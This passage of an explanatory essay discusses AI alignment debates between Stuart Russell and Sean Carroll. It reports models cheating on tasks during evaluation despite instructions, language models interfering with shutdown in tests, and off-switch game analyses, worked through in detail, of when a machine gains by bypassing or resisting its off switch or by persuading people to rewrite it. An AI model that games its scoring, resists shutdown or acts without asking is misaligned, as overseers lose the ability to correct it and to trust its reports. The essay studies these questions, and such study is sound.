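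Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. But cheating rose by 301 per cent on average on coding tasks, compared with 43 per cent on the others. Coding was a large part of the training, so one would expect this difference if the models had learned to cheat there. Unlike METR, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular weakness substantially reduced cheating, but did not end it.

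A capable model doesn't necessarily cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found cheating rates ranging from 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5 per cent of its tasks. The zero means only that Claude used none of the exploits the benchmark checks for, but the difference is still large given that both models can understand the instructions.

These results support Russell against Brooks. A model can correctly identify what a person wants and still do something else, and identifying it more accurately won't fix that on its own. The results also support Russell's view that specification causes the problem, although in these models the faulty objective is a score used during training, not an order like "restore carbon dioxide levels". They are much weaker evidence for a catastrophe, since METR found the cheating it saw fairly harmless and easy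 to spot, partly because o3 openly described what it was doing.

### Instructions and values

Carroll raised a different objection in his 2023 solo episode, when he discussed the well-known thought experiment of a machine that is ordered to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. He said that such an order does not give the machine a value, because values "are not instructions you can't help but follow". Human values come from being living creatures that evolved to survive, with feelings that signal when something is wrong. People build morality by making those feelings more systematic. Language models have no such feelings to start from. He wanted researchers to call their work AI safety instead of "value alignment".

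Russell can accept nearly all of this. He said in a 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute that the goal was not to build machines with the same values as humans. The carbon dioxide machine can do harm without having values, and lacking them makes it more dangerous because nothing in it counters a bad instruction. Carroll's objection is a stronger argument against Mitchell's hope that machines will pick up values from living among us, at least if those machines are language models.

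It also counts against Russell's more recent suggestion that models which imitate people will acquire human goals. But Carroll's contrast between values and instructions doesn't describe o3 very well. METR told it not to cheat and it cheated anyway, so it clearly wasn't cheating because an instruction compelled it to. It had a tendency left over from training, which is neither an instruction nor a value in Carroll's sense.

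### What is a preference?

Russell's remedy is a machine that learns what people want and asks when it is unsure. This depends on people having definite preferences, and Carroll asked whether they do. People don't always know what they want, and their preferences can change or contradict one another.

Russell said experiments suggest that people do rank outcomes fairly consistently, even if they break some of the other rules of rational choice. A harder problem comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished an experiencing self, which feels each moment, from a remembering self, which judges the whole experience afterwards. The remembering self gives most weight to the most intense moment and to the end, rather than adding up all the moments.

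In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. When asked which trial to repeat, most chose the longer one. A helpful machine could either follow that choice or spare them the extra 30 seconds of pain.

Russell thought the remembering self might be more reasonable than it looks. Someone can relive a terrible experience for the rest of their life, so it makes sense to care a lot about its worst moment. This argument is plausible for a trauma but less so for half a minute of cold water.

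Circular preferences are a simpler problem, because an inconsistency in one part of someone's preferences doesn't make the rest useless. No machine can satisfy someone like the buyer who pays three times for one pizza, but that person probably prefers any pizza to starving, so the machine can still make sure they get one.

Even consistent preferences may be impossible to infer from behaviour alone. What a person does depends on what they want and on how they turn wants into actions, and an observer sees only the actions. Suppose a chess champion keeps winning. He may want to win and play well, he may want to lose but be so irrational that he always picks the best move by mistake, or he may want nothing and simply make those moves. All three explanations predict the same games. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational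 agents* (2018) that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the absurd ones can be about as simple as any other. The observer therefore has to assume something about how people choose.

Russell's answer in the 2019 interview was to make the small assumption that people usually make the obvious choice when there is one. If Garry Kasparov resigned every time he could win in one move, it would make no sense to say he wanted to win. If someone takes a thousand dollars over a lump of coal, they prefer the money. The assumption is sensible, and people rely on it every day to understand one another. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that some such assumption is necessary. But it is least useful in the cases where a machine would need the most help, such as a smoker who wants to quit but lights another cigarette. That is also an easy choice, and it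 isn't clear whether the cigarette or the wish to quit shows what the smoker really wants.

Russell told Carroll that the gap between ideal and actual humans was probably the hardest part of his research programme conceptually, and that changing preferences were especially difficult. One problem is deciding whether a machine should serve what a person wants now or what they will want later. Another is how to stop the machine from changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

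He thinks social media already does this. In his account, algorithms that maximise clicks learned to push people towards extremes because extreme users are more predictable. The evidence for this is mixed. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election and found no significant change in polarisation. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, but the study does not support Russell's account.

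The problem also arises without social media, as in the carbon dioxide story, where the machine's second plan was to persuade people not to have children. By the end of the campaign they no longer wanted any, so a machine that served their preferences at that point would have nothing to correct. Learning preferences therefore does not by itself rule out that plan. Russell told Pinker that nobody could prevent such influence completely, because anything a machine does will affect what people want, and that nobody knew which changes were reasonable.

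Russell later worked on this with the computer scientist Micah Carroll and others. Their paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), shows that methods which treat preferences as fixed can reward a machine for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. It compares eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change. Each one either permits some unwanted influence or makes the machine too cautious. For example, a machine that must respect what people wanted at the start can't talk them out of having children, but it may also have to avoid teaching them anything that would change their minds.

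## Control: whether a machine would let itself be switched off

Russell doubted that an off switch would be a reliable safeguard against a highly capable machine with the wrong idea of what people want. He told Carroll that the law requires every robot above a certain size to have a big red off switch, usually on its back. Relying on such a switch to stop a much more capable machine is like planning to recover from a losing position against AlphaGo by playing a better move, when the program has already considered that move and has an answer to it.

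A machine can have a reason to resist being switched off even without a survival instinct. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," Russell says, so a machine told to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it stops people from switching it off. Almost any fixed objective gives a machine the same reason. The argument assumes that the machine can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it, which an ordinary coffee robot can't. Some language models have interfered with shutdown in tests, though this doesn't show that they did it for Russell's reason.

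Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure of what people want. On Mindscape he said that a machine certain of its objective would treat people jumping up and down and shouting "stop" as noise. An uncertain machine would treat the shouting as evidence about what they want. If it found that it could restore carbon dioxide levels by killing everyone, but didn't know whether people want to be alive, it would have good reason to ask first. It would also have good reason to let people switch it off, because its only aim is to give them what they want, and they would use the switch to prevent something they don't want.

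### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, expresses this argument mathematically. A robot that aims to do what is best for a person is considering an action. The person knows how good the action would be for them, but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

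Call the action's value to the person *U*, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once yields the average of *U*, written E[*U*]. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That average is never lower than what the robot gets from acting or switching off:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

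The paper's main theorem is that waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This resembles a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision worse on average.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching off yields 0. Waiting for a person who always judges correctly yields 8 on average, because they allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad.

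Real people make mistakes. A person who errs with probability *e* sometimes blocks the good action, which lowers the average payoff by 8*e*, and sometimes allows the bad one, which lowers it by 4*e*. Waiting now yields 8 − 12*e*, which beats acting only if *e* is below one third. If the person decides by tossing a coin, waiting yields only 2, and the robot has no reason to let itself be switched off.

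*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula in which the two kinds of mistake can have different rates. Applied to this example, it shows that a person who blocks good actions gives the robot more reason to bypass the switch than one who allows bad actions. If the person never blocks the good action, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting without it, however often they allow a bad one. But if they block the good action more than half the time, the robot does better by ignoring them, even if they never allow a bad one.

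A machine should sometimes ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In the paper, this loss of usefulness grows more steeply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

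The robot in the game also has no other way to learn about *U*. If it had one, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this lack of other sources among the conditions the result depends on, along with a reasonably rational person and a robot that isn't overconfident.

### Old and crotchety

Carroll noticed that Russell's machine would work much like Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (a probability for each possibility) and updates it as evidence arrives. He asked whether such machines would "grow old and crotchety" as they became surer of what people want, and Russell replied, "In a sense, yes."

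Suppose the robot in the example learns more about the person and becomes 99 per cent confident that the action is good. Acting now yields 9.7, and waiting for a perfect judge yields 9.9. That advantage of 0.2 disappears if the person errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Few people are that reliable, so the robot could stop deferring well before it is certain.

Russell thought that in practice a machine would never learn enough to predict all of our preferences. Books about what people need and want leave out the colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it to find out. People don't fully know their own preferences either. Russell didn't know whether he would like durian, a smelly fruit that some people love and others can't stand, because he had never tried it. Similarly, a 16-year-old choosing between working in a coal mine and working in a library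 can't know how much they would enjoy either job.

These are good reasons to expect machines to stay uncertain about unfamiliar things. A machine could stop asking about coffee and still ask before it changed the sky. But the durian example also raises a problem for the theorem, which assumes that the person knows how good the action would be. If Russell doesn't know whether he would like durian, the machine learns much less from his decision to allow or stop the action, so it stays uncertain but has less reason to defer to him.

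Russell's other reply was that Bayesian inference becomes certain only when it is correct, as long as the prior is broad enough to include every possible human preference. He admitted that this was "a tall order". If designers managed it, a machine that had stopped asking would be like Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who knows what his employer wants better than his employer does. If the robot's 99 per cent confidence is justified, ignoring a person who errs 5 per cent of the time yields 9.7 instead of about 9.4. The person is therefore better off being ignored, which supports Russell's reply.

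*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes what happens when the confidence isn't justified. In its example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, but a sign error in the machine's program makes it treat the possible values as 2 and 54. When the person tells it to shut down, the machine may change its estimate of which value is right, but carrying on looks better than stopping under either one, so it carries on. Because the machine gave zero probability to the action being bad, the instruction can't raise that probability.

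Carey gives the error a one in ten chance, which leads to the −50 outcome 5 per cent of the time. The average loss from that outcome is 2.5, in a game where the most anyone can gain is 2. A switch that overrides the machine's reasoning makes the game worth playing again, but only if the machine can't avoid situations where the switch works. Carey therefore wants a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. He thinks this could probably fit within Russell's framework.

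This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake they don't know about, and such a mistake can be what stops the theorem from applying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which funded Carey's work, calls a related objection the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrates it with a machine that is supposed to serve people's preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. If the machine is unsure only about the colour, it can learn only about colour from complaints about the paperclips.

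Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, rebuilt the game with machine learning models that infer a person's taste from their choices, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. In their version, the person can't always tell similar options apart. They found that a machine will still leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Carey's example shows that this is not enough, because the machine also has to be uncertain about the right things.

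### When the machine knows more

Russell himself later co-wrote a paper that limits the original theorem. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the person and the machine know different things. In their main example, someone wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only they know which. The machine has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the machine knows which it has. Running the code has these values for the person:

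| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, saying yes would yield −1 on average, so they say no and get 0. On version 2.0, saying yes would yield 2 on average, so they say yes. Always waiting therefore yields 1 on average.

The person and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits for the person's answer only when it has modern code. Legacy code yields 3 or −1, an average of 1. With modern code, the person says yes only to version 2.0, which yields 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.5. The overall average is 1.75, and no other plan does as well.

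So the best machine bypasses the person half the time, although the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. The 2016 theorem avoids this by assuming that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always wait in that case, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything the person knows. The original theorem is least reassuring about machines that know far more than people do, which are the ones people worry most about switching off.

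The machine could fix this by telling the person which code it has. They would then run only matching code, which yields 2, and the person would make every decision. This works whenever the machine can share everything it has observed, but a very capable machine may know too much to share. The paper shows that limited communication can lead the best machine to wait less often than it would with none. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can have the same effect.

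In this game, the person benefits when the machine bypasses them, since it is working on their behalf and the worst result of its acting alone is −1. But an observer couldn't easily tell this machine from one with Carey's sign error, because both act without asking.

### Tiny little worlds

Carroll asked whether Russell had written algorithms with this kind of uncertainty and watched them behave. "Yes, in tiny little worlds," Russell said. These were small grids with a simulated person and robot. In one, the person leads the robot around a pit to teach it where not to go. In others, the two work out a routine in which the robot returns to ask a question, gets a yes or no, and then does the right thing.

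Five years later, *AssistanceZero* used a much bigger world. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person can see a plan of the house but the assistant can't, so it has to work it out from what the person does. Each correct change to a block earns them both a point, and each wrong change loses them both a point.

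A standard reinforcement learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warned that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building. Their method trains a network to predict the house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to search through possible plans, much as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero does in board games.

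The resulting assistant built about 26 per cent of the house when working with a simulated person, and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3 per cent. Sixteen people also built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. They gave the new assistant 3.1 on average, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed by how the new assistant handled corrections. When they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

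That is good evidence that a machine can learn from correction without a special rule for it, as Russell had told Carroll. It is much weaker evidence about control, because a house has a definite plan, a misplaced block does little harm, and the game has no off switch.

As of 2026, no leading developer has said that it trains its models this way. The usual method still starts with imitation and then rewards answers that people rate highly or that pass a program's check. *AssistanceZero* leaves language models to future work but sketches how to train them. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. The judge would see the task description, which should make it harder to fool than the user. But its verdict would only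 be a proxy for what the user wants, so the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Rewriting its own motives

Near the end of the conversation, Carroll asked how anyone could be sure that a superintelligent machine wouldn't change the motives its designers had given it. The coffee argument partly answers him, though Russell didn't use it in his reply. A machine that drops the goal of fetching coffee probably won't fetch any, so a machine with that goal has a reason to keep it.

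Russell said computer scientists can already prove that some programs do what their specification requires. For programs that learn, the proofs typically show that performance will very probably come within a small margin of the target. Researchers can also prove that a program will never overwrite itself. Russell hopes to prove that a whole system will keep following his principles however good its learning components become.

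Russell thought it would be much harder to prove that the software would never persuade a person to rewrite it. He compared this to what security researchers call a side channel, a route that a proof leaves out. Someone may prove that a security protocol is correct, but a spy can still pick up the sound of the keyboard by bouncing a laser off the office window. With AI, the side channel is the people who talk to the machine. A proof about a program covers what the program can do to its own memory. To cover persuasion too, it would need an accurate account of how people respond to anything the machine might tell them.

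Russell later co-wrote a more general proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It calls for AI systems to come with a mathematical safety guarantee, based on a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Russell and his co-authors argue that testing isn't enough. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

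Their world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, so it would have to include persuasion. They suggest overestimating what could happen where exact prediction is impossible. A cautious model might assume that the machine can persuade anyone to do anything, but then hardly any machine that talks to people would pass.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to the whole approach in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He adds that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson is also very sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques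 of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the framework, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

The idea still has support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety guaranteed by design. But the largest attempt to put the idea into practice, a £59 million programme backed by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and originally led by Dalrymple, has changed course. The programme aimed to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

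AI then advanced faster than the programme had planned for. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had dropped plans to fund a dedicated team to develop AI for the programme because he expected many of the abilities it needed to arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that the programme moved £18 million into verification tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity.

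The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now focuses on tools that let AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. Hatfield-Dodds broadly likes this use of verification but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Ammann accepts part of his main objection. She writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people have to check carefully.
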